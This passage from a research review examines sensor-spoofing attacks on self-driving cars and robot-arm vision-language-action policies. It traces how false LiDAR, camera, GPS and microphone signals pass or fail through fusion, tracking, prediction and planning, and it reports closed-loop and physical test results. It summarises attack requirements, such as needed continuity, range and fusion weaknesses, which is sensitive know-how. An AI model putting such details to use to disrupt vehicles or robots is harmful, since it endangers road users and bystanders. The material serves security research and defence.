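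Ratings can also become outdated quickly. In 2023 the record range for a physical LiDAR attack was 15 metres. The 2025 roadside system reached 110 metres, though it needed an expensive installation and suited only flat, straight roads. Money and engineering effort extended the range in that case, so the 7.7 metres for inertial sensors may not be a physical limit.

The table lists the main results. "Setting" describes where the researchers took their measurements. None of these results alone shows what a complete vehicle or robot would do.

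| Sensor | Effect shown | Setting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with merged exposures | Darkening, overexposure, lost detail (Domeke and colleagues) | Eight camera platforms; one stationary driver-assistance test | Needs line of sight and low to moderate daylight; does not establish a failure of detection or control |
| Thermal camera | Missed pedestrians, false obstacles (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Three cameras; recorded data and drives at up to 40 km/h | Assumes knowledge of the camera's image processing |
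| Older LiDAR | False objects of a chosen shape, missing objects (Sato and colleagues) | Indoor and outdoor tests, plus detectors run on modelled data | Chosen shapes possible on only one model |
| Newer LiDAR, randomised timing | Missing objects; scattered false points (Sato and colleagues, Sato and colleagues) | Stationary tests and a private road at up to 60 km/h | Flat, straight road; costly equipment; robotaxi companies' own LiDARs not covered |
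| Newer LiDAR, pulse fingerprint | Missing objects (Sato and colleagues) | Stationary tests and a private road at up to 60 km/h | Needs partial knowledge of the scan; unclear result at close range |
| Radar | Added, removed or moved objects (*MadRadar*) | Case studies with a physical prototype | Earlier work assumed a known waveform; few products compared |
| Microphone | False speech (Xiao and colleagues) | Survey of tests with ultrasound, laser light and electrical interference | Range trades off against portability |
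| Inertial sensor | False motion (Xiao and colleagues) | Survey of tests at up to 7.7 metres | Needs the resonant frequency of the particular sensor |
| Satellite navigation receiver | False position (*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*) | Review of attacks on robotic vehicles | The receiver is only one of several inputs to a vehicle's position estimate |

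## From a false reading to a wrong manoeuvre in modular driving software

In the LiDAR tests of 2023 and 2025, object detectors detected nonexistent cars and missed a real pedestrian, but no planner acted on their output. In a modular stack, a false detection must pass through sensor fusion, tracking, prediction and planning before the car brakes or steers. Each module can correct the error, pass it on or enlarge it.

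### A map of how errors travel

A 2025 review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones draws these routes as an error-propagation graph with three kinds of node. An attack node is the first thing the attacker controls, such as a laser aimed at a LiDAR. An error node is something that has become wrong inside the software, such as an object list that includes a car that is not on the road. An impact node is a physical result, such as hard braking, leaving the road or a collision.

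An arrow joins two nodes only if the second module uses the corrupted output of the first. Many arrows also have a condition. For example, a false LiDAR object reaches the planner only if sensor fusion gives the LiDAR more weight than the other sensors.

Whether an error survives depends on attributes attached to the nodes:

- Precision is how accurately the attacker can produce one particular error. Placing a false car at a chosen spot takes high precision, while scattering points at random takes little.
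- Continuity is how well the error lasts from frame to frame. The review rates it no higher than medium if the attack works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames, and low if it works only now and then.
- Intensity is the size of the error.
- Distance is how far from the vehicle the false or missing object appears.

Two more attributes record whether the attack still works when the vehicle and the object are moving. An error needs at least medium continuity to disturb tracking and high continuity to disturb prediction. It leads to braking or a collision only if it appears close to the vehicle.

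The graph contains no probabilities, so it can't show how likely an error is to reach the brakes. Suppose an error has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of four modules, given that it got through the one before. Its chance of reaching the brakes is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent per module it is about 6 per cent, but the graph would look the same. Fifteen specialists checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated each part correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. Their familiarity with the paper helped them spot mistakes, but it may also have made them too ready to accept that an attack would work.

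### A false LiDAR object, step by step

For a false object created by LiDAR spoofing, the review gives this path:

LiDAR spoofing → false LiDAR detection → (if LiDAR dominates fusion) → false object → planning error → braking

Injected points must first cause the LiDAR's object detector to report a false object. A 2023 survey of nine LiDARs found this much harder to do on units with randomised pulse timing.

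The step shown by the second arrow depends on how the software fuses data from its sensors. The camera shows an empty road where the LiDAR shows a car. If the software gives the LiDAR more weight, the false car enters the object list that the later modules share. If it requires the camera to agree, the false car stays off the list and the attack fails.

The false object must then have medium continuity and appear close to a moving vehicle. It has to last for several frames before the planner treats it as an obstacle, but it can flicker, because the tracker retains recently detected objects through short gaps so that the car doesn't lose track of real ones, such as pedestrians. In the review, tracking can therefore raise an error's continuity from medium to high.

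Making a false object appear close to the car is harder, because a real object nearby returns a dense cloud of points that a convincing fake has to match. Only a near phantom forces an emergency stop, since a distant one leaves time for the car to slow gently and for later frames to correct the mistake.

The software works as its designers intended at the last two arrows. The planner stops the car for an obstacle in its path, and the only error is that the obstacle does not exist. Whether anyone is hurt depends on the traffic behind the car.

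Hiding a real object follows almost the same path but needs high continuity, because a tracker tolerates an occasional missed detection. It also ends in a collision instead of braking, so by the review's account it is both more harmful and more demanding.

### What tracking and smoothing remove

Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

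new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the filter gives more weight to its prediction than to the sensor. Suppose K stays at 0.2 and a false reading places a stationary car five metres from its true position. One false frame moves the estimate by one metre, and correct frames afterwards pull it back. If the false reading continues, the error after n frames is 5 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres, or about 3.4 metres after five frames and 4.5 metres after ten. Real filters adjust K as they run, and many discard a measurement that lies too far from the prediction. Both features protect better against a sudden error than against one that grows gradually.

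Hiding an object from a tracker takes a long run of missed detections. According to *ControlLoc* (2024), an attack on camera object detection alone must succeed in at least 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to get past tracking, so the detector can recognise the object in only one of them. The figure depends on how long the tracker keeps an object after detections stop, which engineers choose, and simpler systems drop objects sooner. *RACF* (2026) describes an experiment with a small-scale car in which a visual patch stopped the detector from finding a stop sign. When the patch was present for half a second, the detector missed the sign for seven or eight frames and the attack succeeded half the time. The success rate rose to 90 per cent at one second and 100 per cent at three. The patch was not a signal injection, but the later modules receive the same output when either kind of attack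 makes the detector miss an object.

Attackers also have difficulty keeping a forecast of another vehicle's path wrong over time. The review cites a study of trajectory prediction in which misleading the forecast over six frames was substantially harder than misleading it once.

Production-style software adds further smoothing that research pipelines often leave out. Researchers commonly connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving system. Baidu's Apollo, for example, also smooths an object's recorded path before forecasting where it will go, and may skip the forecast if the object is moving too slowly. Engineers added these steps because detectors make mistakes in ordinary traffic, not as a security measure.

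### What sensor fusion removes

Fusion protects a car by giving each sensor a limited say. In a simple version, two position estimates x₁ and x₂ have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the software combines them as

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so that the more certain sensor gets more weight. Suppose counterfeit satellite signals shift a car's GPS position by ten metres. If GPS has a typical error of one metre and the LiDAR-based estimate has one of ten centimetres, GPS gets about 1 per cent of the weight and the fused position moves by only ten centimetres. But if the LiDAR estimate worsens until its typical error is two metres, GPS gets 80 per cent of the weight and the fused position moves by eight metres.

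Xiao and colleagues describe research that found this weakness in a real self-driving fusion algorithm that combined GPS, LiDAR and inertial sensors. When the LiDAR and inertial data were both uncertain, GPS dominated the result, so an attacker could take it over by spoofing GPS. They report a similar finding for systems that estimate a vehicle's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Fusion usually reduces the effect of a single false sensor, but how much depends on how reliable the other sensors are at that moment.

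Object detection raises a different difficulty because an object is either on the list or not. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can't hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR alone as long as the camera still detects the pedestrian, but a phantom object in the LiDAR data is enough to stop the car. If two sensors must agree, a phantom in one sensor no longer stops the car, but hiding a real object from one of them can keep the car from braking. Real systems use confidence scores and learned models instead of such simple rules, but they face the same trade-off. Redundancy also has proven limits when an attacker can reach several sensors.

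Few studies have measured how much sensor fusion helps in practice. The review lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only four against a system with fusion. The published results do not show whether the other 55 would succeed against such a system. The review considers fusion a serious obstacle to attacks on one sensor, citing benchmarks in which fused detectors were more robust. However, it also notes that fusion does not guarantee robustness in general, and that attacks designed with fusion in mind can still bias the combined result.

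### How prediction enlarges a small error

A prediction module estimates an object's speed from its recent positions and extends its path into the future. If the current position is wrong by e₀ and the estimated speed is wrong by v, a straight-line forecast T seconds ahead is wrong by

e(T) = e₀ + v · T

If a parked car's reported position drifts five centimetres towards the lane in each frame, at ten frames a second, it is wrong by half a metre after one second. That error might not matter to a passing vehicle, but the drift also looks like a sideways speed of half a metre per second. A forecast four seconds ahead is therefore wrong by 2.5 metres and may put the parked car in the lane. Tracking offers little protection here because it is designed for objects that move smoothly, as this one appears to.

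*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports a case of this kind caused by a fixed pattern on another vehicle, with no false signal injected into the sensor. The pattern looked different as the viewing angle changed, and the perception software misplaced the vehicle by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres. The prediction error reached 2.82 metres, and the approaching car braked hard. The pattern's effect on position stayed below a metre, so it might have seemed tolerable in a test of the detector alone. This is a single illustrative case, and the paper warns that other trackers, fusion methods and planners may respond differently.

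In 2024 Lou and colleagues produced a similar effect outside simulation by placing objects around a parked car. The objects disturbed LiDAR detection enough for the prediction software to forecast that the parked car would move, and the victim car braked to give way to it. According to the review, this probably would not work against Apollo, which does not forecast the paths of parked cars. Apollo also uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes, so an attack that exploits the predictor can work only in those conditions.

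Even when an error is amplified, the attacker must control the original error precisely and continuously, because the drift has to run in the right direction for long enough. Laser, infrared and strong-light attacks are hard to align, and weather and other objects distort them further. The literature appears to conflict on how much the attacker must know about the target. The review finds that many studies assume full knowledge of the model and that attacks without it are usually weaker, whereas *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) finds that nearly every attack it covers needed no prior knowledge of the system. The two papers may be counting different kinds of knowledge, since an attacker can know a published detector in full without knowing anything about the car that contains it.

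### False positions

A detection error affects one object at a time, but an error in the car's own position affects everything the software places on a map, including lane lines, other vehicles and the planned route.

LiDAR-based localisation estimates how the vehicle has moved by aligning each new cloud of points with earlier ones. Buildings and walls give the software many surfaces to match, so engineers consider it reliable in cities and indoors. Earlier spoofing attacks succeeded mostly in open areas with few features.

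*D-SLAMSpoof* tested that reliability with false points designed to mislead the matching. In simulation, the researchers placed an attacker at 100 positions along each of three recorded courses and ran three localisation programs on the altered data. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least three metres. On average, the new method succeeded in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for an older method that injected a fixed false wall. In an indoor experiment with real lasers, the success rate was nearly 100 per cent for all three programs.

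In the indoor test, the target was a set of sensors arranged like those of a mobile robot, and no controller used the false position to steer. Each rate came from 100 runs that repeated the computation on the recorded data with different random starting values, so the rates measure how consistently the programs failed more than how often the physical attack would work. The LiDAR was the VLP-16, the old model with predictable timing, and the attacker knew its scan pattern and the route in advance.

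The error is still large compared with a traffic lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites an earlier estimate that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, can take a car out of its lane. An error of three metres is about ten times the first figure. A driving system that relied on a position this inaccurate and had no independent view of the lane markings would probably leave the road, although this experiment did not test such a system.

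Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with an inertial sensor. They failed anyway, because they used the inertial data to help with the matching and then accepted the result without checking it against that data. The researchers then added a separate check that compared the estimated movement with the movement implied by the inertial data alone. In simulation, it detected 97 per cent of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. When it raised an alarm, the system discarded the LiDAR position and continued on inertial data until the attack ended.

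### From component success to system failure

There is evidence that perception errors often have no effect on driving, but most studies of attacks don't check whether they do. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, found that only 25.4 per cent of the studies they surveyed had measured an attack's effect on the whole driving system. For attacks on camera object detection, the most heavily studied kind, the share was 7.4 per cent. They also list cases in which detection errors had no effect on driving, for example because the object was still too far away for automatic braking to matter.

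A year later, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading methods for hiding stop signs from cameras. It ran them against four popular detectors in a complete simulated driving system, with tracking, planning and control. The best attack fooled its detector in more than 70 per cent of frames on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at speeds common on roads with stop signs.

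A simple calculation shows how both results are possible. If an attack hides a sign in 70 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding it in ten consecutive frames is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3 per cent. Once the car has detected the sign in a few frames, the tracker retains it. But frames in real driving are not independent, and an attack may succeed only at long range or only at short range, so an average over all frames is a poor guide to how the attack performs over the car's whole approach to the sign.

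These attacks used printed patterns, which change in appearance as a car approaches. The effect of signal injection may be more persistent. In the 2025 road test by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the detector missed a pedestrian almost all the time until the car was near, which is far closer to the continuous failure needed to fool a tracker. The stop-sign result is therefore strong evidence against treating a detector's failure rate as a crash rate, but weaker evidence that a tracker would have saved that pedestrian.

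### Two cases that reached the brakes

In two experiments with real vehicles, false readings got past the planner. Neither experiment involved signal injection, so they are evidence only about the stages after the sensor.

The first used mirrors, which can send a LiDAR's pulses on a detour to another surface and back. The LiDAR calculates positions as if the pulses had travelled in a straight line, so its point cloud shows an object where there is only empty space. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in a car park on a Kia Soul running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove itself at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board.

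The phantom passed through the modules in the order the graph suggests. Over several frames, the mapping software marked a block of space as occupied. The object detector labelled the weakest phantoms "unknown" with low confidence, but later modules still treated them as obstacles. It classified stronger ones as a car, with up to 74 per cent confidence. In every successful attack, the planner issued a stop command and the car stopped. In some runs the phantom appeared well before a turn, and in others it appeared within a few metres, when the car was already turning, and made it stop abruptly.

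Yahia and colleagues also modelled the consequences in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. That vehicle followed simple rules for keeping its distance, so the result shows that a collision is possible but not how often one would happen. The physical tests took place at low speed in clear, dry weather, with one family of LiDAR. The mirrors also hid a real traffic cone from the car's map of free space, but the tests of self-driving behaviour covered only phantom obstacles.

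The detector in these tests worked from LiDAR data, so the tests already met the condition that LiDAR dominates. Yahia and colleagues propose comparing LiDAR with cameras, but explain that the comparison may be inconclusive. A LiDAR object with no counterpart in the camera image could be a phantom or a real obstacle that the camera can't see in the dark. A cautious system might brake in both cases.

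The second experiment involved stereo cameras, which estimate distance from the small difference between two views. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have focal length f, a point that shifts by d between the images lies at distance Z = f·B/d. To measure d, the software has to find the same point in both images. If a surface has a repeating pattern, the software may match one stripe with its neighbour and so get both d and the distance wrong.

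In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on one commercial camera. In a real driving setting, half a second of false depth triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and simulations extended the result to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger a response such as braking. This shows that the false distance passed through the software and led to a braking decision. The mirror test is firmer evidence of a car's actual movement.

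Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. In those cases it is an ordinary safety problem that developers might find in normal testing.

Half a second is much shorter than the 60 frames that *ControlLoc* gives for hiding an object from a tracker, but the two figures concern different failures. Emergency braking has to respond quickly to an object that suddenly appears close, so its designers can't require a long run of consistent frames. A tracker should be slow to drop a pedestrian. Both choices are sensible, and together they make it easier to stop a modern driving system with a false object than to make it hit a hidden one.

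### The dispute over system-level harm

Xiao and colleagues argue that feedback control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception cannot "completely defend" against false signals. The error-propagation review stresses how often the same features weaken an attack. The two papers share much of their evidence, but readers could draw opposite conclusions from them.

Feedback control can either limit or worsen the effects of a false reading. A controller measures the result of its last action and corrects any difference from the target, so it can absorb brief disturbances. Xiao and colleagues report that drone flight controllers are immune to most of the rapid oscillations that sound produces in a gyroscope. A controller can also detect an implausible reading by comparing it with the approximate result expected from its last action. But if it acts on a false reading, it will correct for an error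 that does not exist. For example, a camera stabiliser that receives false motion data can shake the camera.

They make the same two points about intelligent perception. A neural network responds to its input in complex ways, so an attacker who can only add crude noise may have no effect. An attacker who knows the network's weaknesses can do much more with the same signal.

The two positions are compatible. Xiao and colleagues make a claim about guarantees, so a single successful attack is enough to support it. Their examples include the capture of a fusion algorithm through GPS and the failure of two LiDAR-inertial localisation programs, but these could not show that most attacks succeed. The review makes a claim about the typical published attack, which was designed against one component, often without accounting for the rest of the system. The stop-sign study supports that claim well for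 printed patterns, though it could not show that a better attack would fail.

Researchers still disagree about whether the 55 attacks that nobody has tested under fusion would work against it. Most might be expected to fail given fusion's record, but the exceptions suggest that an attacker would adapt until one worked. We can't settle this by counting published attacks, because they are not a random sample of what a determined opponent would try. The few tests under fusion are also a poor guide to the untested attacks, since some of the tested ones were designed to defeat fusion.

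The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. The review's caution is less warranted for needless braking, because a brief error is enough to cause it, fusion may resolve a conflict between sensors by stopping, and a real car has already stopped for an obstacle that was not there. The caution is well founded for a collision with a hidden person. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a newer LiDAR at road speed, but a person was driving, and no camera or tracker was used to check the LiDAR's output. A closed-track test with the complete system in control and a dummy in the road would supply the missing evidence, but only for the stack tested. Models that map sensor data directly to actions would need separate tests.

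## Closed-loop tests of learned planners and robot policies

A learned planner may not produce a list of detected objects that other software could use to check a false car against the camera image. Its intermediate results are internal numbers, and an engineer cannot easily tell from them whether the model has detected a pedestrian. It may also lack a tracker that keeps an object's position when detection fails for a few frames, though it may have learned to do something equivalent in training. Testers have to find out by observing what the car or robot does.

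Most tests of learned planners are open-loop. They replay recorded driving, have the model plan a path at each moment and compare it with the human driver's path, so a bad choice has no effect on the next frame. Such a test can make a model look far less dependent on its sensors than it is. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which blanking the cameras hardly worsened planners' results on a standard set of recordings. A car's present speed and heading predict its next few seconds fairly well, so an attack that wiped out the cameras could look harmless in an open-loop test. Results also depend on the measure used. According to *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the well-known planners UniAD and VAD stayed close to the recorded path when their sensor data were corrupted but did badly on collisions.

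In a closed-loop test the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes what it senses next.

### How an error feeds on itself

A simplified calculation shows why the loop matters. Let e be the car's distance from where it should be. At each step a false reading adds a new error b, and the model's steering leaves a share λ of the existing error uncorrected:

e_{t+1} = λ·e_t + b

Suppose b is 10 centimetres and the false reading is the same size in three cases that differ only in λ. If λ is 0.5, the error levels off at b/(1 − λ), or 20 centimetres, however long the attack lasts. If λ is 1, the model corrects none of the error, and the car is two metres off course after 20 steps. If λ is 1.2, because the model's response to an unfamiliar view increases the error, the car is almost 19 metres off course after 20 steps.

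A real model has no fixed λ. Many of these models learn by copying demonstrations of competent driving or handling, which contain few views from a car halfway off the road. A model may therefore correct small errors well and large ones badly. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) argues for closed-loop tests because unfamiliar situations and accumulating mistakes may reveal flaws that replayed recordings miss.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in robot arms in their survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. A false image changes the start of a chunk of movements, which changes the camera's viewpoint and so the next image. They conclude that the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to its danger. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) add in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that working in chunks makes the robot replan less often, which smooths its motion but gives it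 fewer chances to detect errors.

### Two driving models on one simulated route

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few closed-loop tests of sensor attacks on end-to-end driving models. They used the CARLA simulator and two published models that combine camera images with LiDAR. Transfuser merges the two inputs into a single internal summary and predicts the next points on the car's path. Interfuser also produces a readable map of nearby objects and passes its output through a safety controller that constrains the final commands, so it falls between a modular stack and a fully opaque model.

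The researchers edited the camera images and left the data from LiDAR and every other sensor unchanged. One edit blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound on the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser. Another added coloured strips to imitate electromagnetic interference with the circuits that carry the image. They also tested faint ghost objects added directly to the pixels, a digital attack that falls outside signal injection. They assumed an attacker who could not inspect or query the driving model and aimed only to disrupt it, not to cause a particular outcome.

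The main measure was the driving score:

DS = R × P

R is the percentage of the route the car completes. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The simulator multiplies it by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

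The table gives the results for blur.

| Model | Frames blurred | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser | Every eleventh | 100% | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Transfuser | Every fourth | 100% | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Transfuser | All | 64.8% | 11 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Interfuser | None | 74.2% | 0 | 0 | 74.24 |
| Interfuser | Every eleventh | 100% | 0 | 1 | 70 |
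| Interfuser | Every fourth | 74.7% | 1 | 1 | 26.13 |
| Interfuser | All | 9.2% | 2 | 1 | 1.47 |

Continuous blur ruined both models' driving. Interfuser covered about a tenth of the route and spent 45 per cent of that driving outside its lane. Both models' LiDAR worked perfectly throughout, but the sensor fusion each had learned did not shift enough weight to it to keep the car on course.

Sahu and colleagues credit the safety controller with Interfuser's smaller losses overall. That explanation is plausible for occasional blur, but the controller did not keep the car in its lane when every frame was bad. It also made ordinary driving worse. Even without an attack, Interfuser drove slowly, stopped needlessly and ran out of time before finishing the route.

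This makes Interfuser's scores hard to compare, and the small drop from 74.24 to 70 probably understates the loss of safety. In the clean run, the car timed out without committing an offence. With every eleventh frame blurred, it finished the route but ran a red light.

At 20 frames a second, one bad frame in eleven is about two a second. A conventional tracker would normally tolerate that, but Transfuser hit two vehicles under those conditions. If this result held up over many runs, it would be a striking sign of fragility.

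### One run per setting

Each figure in these tables comes from a single attempt at one 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic. Sahu and colleagues note that the simulator has some randomness, and that a slight change in one action alters how the surrounding traffic behaves. The driving score magnifies these chance differences, because one collision with a vehicle removes 40 per cent of the remaining score. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of a gap between scores of 60 and 100 is due to the attack.

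The results for coloured strips suggest that chance played a large part. Five of the 18 attacked runs scored a perfect 100. Transfuser scored 100 with the most severe strips on every fourth frame, but 21.6 with the same strips on every eleventh. Three of Interfuser's attacked runs scored higher than its clean run. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depended on whether the strips happened to cover something important in the image. They may be right, but chance differences in traffic would produce the same irregular pattern.

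Near-zero scores can also result from quite different events. With every frame blurred, Transfuser scored 0.13 after driving more than 700 metres and committing 14 offences. With the most severe strips on every frame, it scored 0.26 because it got stuck after about three metres, having committed no offences. Both runs count as a collapse in driving performance, but only the first would have hurt people, at least on that route.

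The tests used edited images, so they assume that an attacker could maintain the distortion on a moving car. The published examples show it in the left, centre and right cameras at once. Sound has blurred the images of real cameras, but nobody has shown that an attacker can produce this distortion in three cameras at once for a kilometre, which is much harder.

The result for continuous blur holds despite these objections. Both models failed badly, and a fall from 100 to 0.13 is too large to attribute to traffic. The tables are not enough to rank the two models or to establish how rarely an attacker could strike and still cause a crash.

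Tests of ordinary sensor faults have used broader designs. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) replays each of 36 CARLA routes with the camera degraded, the LiDAR degraded, or both. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests five models on ten routes with severe image noise. The same designs would suit attacks, and repeating each run a few times would add little difficulty.

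*Bench2Drive*, which has 220 routes, was designed to improve on fixed routes such as the one Sahu and colleagues used, and is now the dominant closed-loop test for end-to-end driving. But *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found several faults in its scoring. The benchmark's comfort measure mostly reflected how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. Its default controller can also replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so an attacked model might stay on the road with help it would not get in a real car.

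### Newer driving models and hidden hazards

Transfuser and Interfuser date from 2023 or earlier. The most recent evidence on the driving VLAs that followed them comes from tests with simulated glare, fog, blur and dirt. These are natural faults, not attacks, and the main tests are open-loop or nearly so. The results are still relevant to signal injection, because a laser or bright lamp can also obscure part of a camera's view.

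Fu and colleagues ran the same tests on ten families of driving VLAs. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans out of 100 while other traffic follows its recorded course, three released models (ReCogDrive, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA) lost between 1.94 and 7.18 points on average under blur and dimming. AutoVLA lost the most, falling from 89.5 to 80.4 when the images were dimmed. Scores on clean images predicted robustness only weakly, as snow reversed the order of 17 of 55 pairs of models.

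The seven-point loss hardly conflicts with Transfuser's collapse under blur, because the two tests used different scoring and different strengths of blur. NAVSIM also starts each of the model's plans from the position a competent driver had reached, so e in the earlier equation returns to zero before every test and errors cannot accumulate.

*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tests how a planner responds when a hazard is hidden from its camera. Guo and Song took 691 recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path and added a dark smear or a patch of glare to the front camera image. One version of each scene had the patch over the hazard, and the other had a patch of the same severity at the same height on the opposite side of the frame. Both versions damage the image about equally, so any difference in the planner's response comes from hiding the hazard.

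AutoVLA's planned path hit a road user in 16.1 per cent of clean scenes. The figure was 20.9 per cent with the smear over the hazard and 16.9 per cent with the smear elsewhere. These are not crash rates, because a car in traffic would replan many times during each five-second plan. Among the scenes that became collisions only when the hazard was hidden, 92 per cent of the plans went farther than in the clean scenes, by 5.4 metres on average, so the model treated the hidden area much as it would open road.

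Impromptu-VLA also kept or raised its speed. Qwen-Drive slowed down, planning about a metre less progress over five seconds, and its collision rate in these scenes did not rise significantly. A learned planner can therefore respond cautiously to losing part of its view without an explicit rule to do so. But fog, which lowers contrast everywhere without hiding anything completely, raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the same scenes, though not significantly in a held-out set. Guo and Song also tested smears on a larger set of daylight scenes and on night recordings. The model still slowed, but its collision rate was 1.7 points higher in daylight and 9 points higher at night when the smear covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere.

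The collision rate depended heavily on how long the fault lasted. AutoVLA receives four frames from each camera, covering the last second and a half. When glare spoiled only the newest frame, the three earlier ones still showed the hazard, and the collision rate was 16.6 per cent, indistinguishable from the rate with clean frames. Many VLAs for robots use only the current image and lack this protection. AutoVLA collided more often when all four frames were spoiled, which suggests that the protection would weaken if an attacker kept the signal on.

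### Four robot policies in simulation

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of sensor attacks on robots. It tests four VLAs that control a robot arm (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast), each against eight attacks from earlier research. Six of the attacks target cameras and two target microphones.

The researchers recorded some of the physical effects, such as the pattern a laser leaves in an image, and added them to a simulated robot's camera images. They also reproduced distortions that earlier studies had documented. Light can wash out the picture, overlay a projected image or add coloured strips. Electromagnetic interference can also add strips, or truncate the picture so that part of it is missing and another part appears in the wrong place. Ultrasound aimed at an image stabiliser causes blur. One attack on the microphone jammed the user's instruction,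 and the other spoofed an extra instruction telling the robot not to move.

The simulated tasks came in four sets. One varied the position of objects, another the type of object, and a third the goal. The fourth consisted of long tasks with several stages. The measure was the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task.

OpenVLA failed almost completely under strong blur, strong laser light or a truncated image. The other three models did much better, and success rates fell most on long tasks. Under the strongest blur, pi0's completion rate fell from 97 to 82 per cent on tasks that varied object positions and from 85 to 31 per cent on long tasks. This is consistent with errors building up over a task, although long tasks also give a robot more separate chances to fail.

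Lu and colleagues attribute the better results partly to the number of cameras. The three stronger models take images from several viewpoints, such as one of the whole table and one from the robot's wrist. When one image is unclear, another may still show where the object is relative to the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT also receives the positions of the robot's joints, so it can locate its own arm even when the images don't show it. Combining these inputs is again a form of sensor fusion, which the models learn during training.

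A second camera could reasonably explain why some models withstand the attacks better, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because the models also differ in training data and in how they generate movements. Lu and colleagues do not specify which cameras the simulated attacks reached, and a second view helps much less if it is distorted too. A fair test would compare versions of one model with one camera and with two. Lu and colleagues also suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have memorised which actions go with which scene, and so can finish a familiar task without needing much from the image.

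The microphone results support that second idea. When the spoken instruction was jammed, pi0-fast still completed between 31 and 65 per cent of tasks in the three sets where each scene had its own usual instruction, presumably by inferring the instruction from the scene. It completed 7 per cent in the set where one scene could call for several different goals.

Spoofed speech did more harm to the model that was better at following instructions. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that makes it follow instructions closely, and an injected command to stay still cut its success rate to between 0 and 7 per cent. Pi0-fast was almost unaffected. This counts as robustness in the results table, but a robot that ignores an attacker's command to stop may also ignore the same command from its owner.

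### The same attacks on a real arm

Lu and colleagues then sent real signals to the cameras and microphone of a physical robot arm. Under each condition, each model tried ten times to pick up a block and place it somewhere else. The table compares these results with those from the simulation. The percentages show the range across the four sets of simulated tasks, with camera attacks at their strongest level, and the fractions show successes on the real arm.

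| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54–88%; 5/10 | 95–98%; 8/10 | 85–99%; 10/10 | 60–97%; 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0/10 | 6–88%; 0/10 | 24–78%; 0/10 | 36–85%; 0/10 |
| Projected image | 11–67%; 0/10 | 81–98%; 1/10 | 77–98%; 1/10 | 59–98%; 0/10 |
| Strips from interference | 16–65%; 0/10 | 90–99%; 0/10 | 81–99%; 6/10 | 54–99%; 0/10 |
| Truncated image | 0–8%; 0/10 | 27–96%; 0/10 | 45–95%; 0/10 | 48–95%; 0/10 |
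| Strips from laser light | 0–12%; 0/10 | 52–95%; 0/10 | 40–96%; 3/10 | 51–94%; 0/10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0%; 0/10 | 9–91%; 0/10 | 31–83%; 1/10 | 41–96%; 0/10 |
| Jammed instruction | 0%; 0/10 | 10–98%; 7/10 | 5–28%; 0/10 | 7–65%; 3/10 |
| Spoofed instruction | 28–78%; 3/10 | 0–7%; 0/10 | 57–92%; 9/10 | 64–98%; 9/10 |

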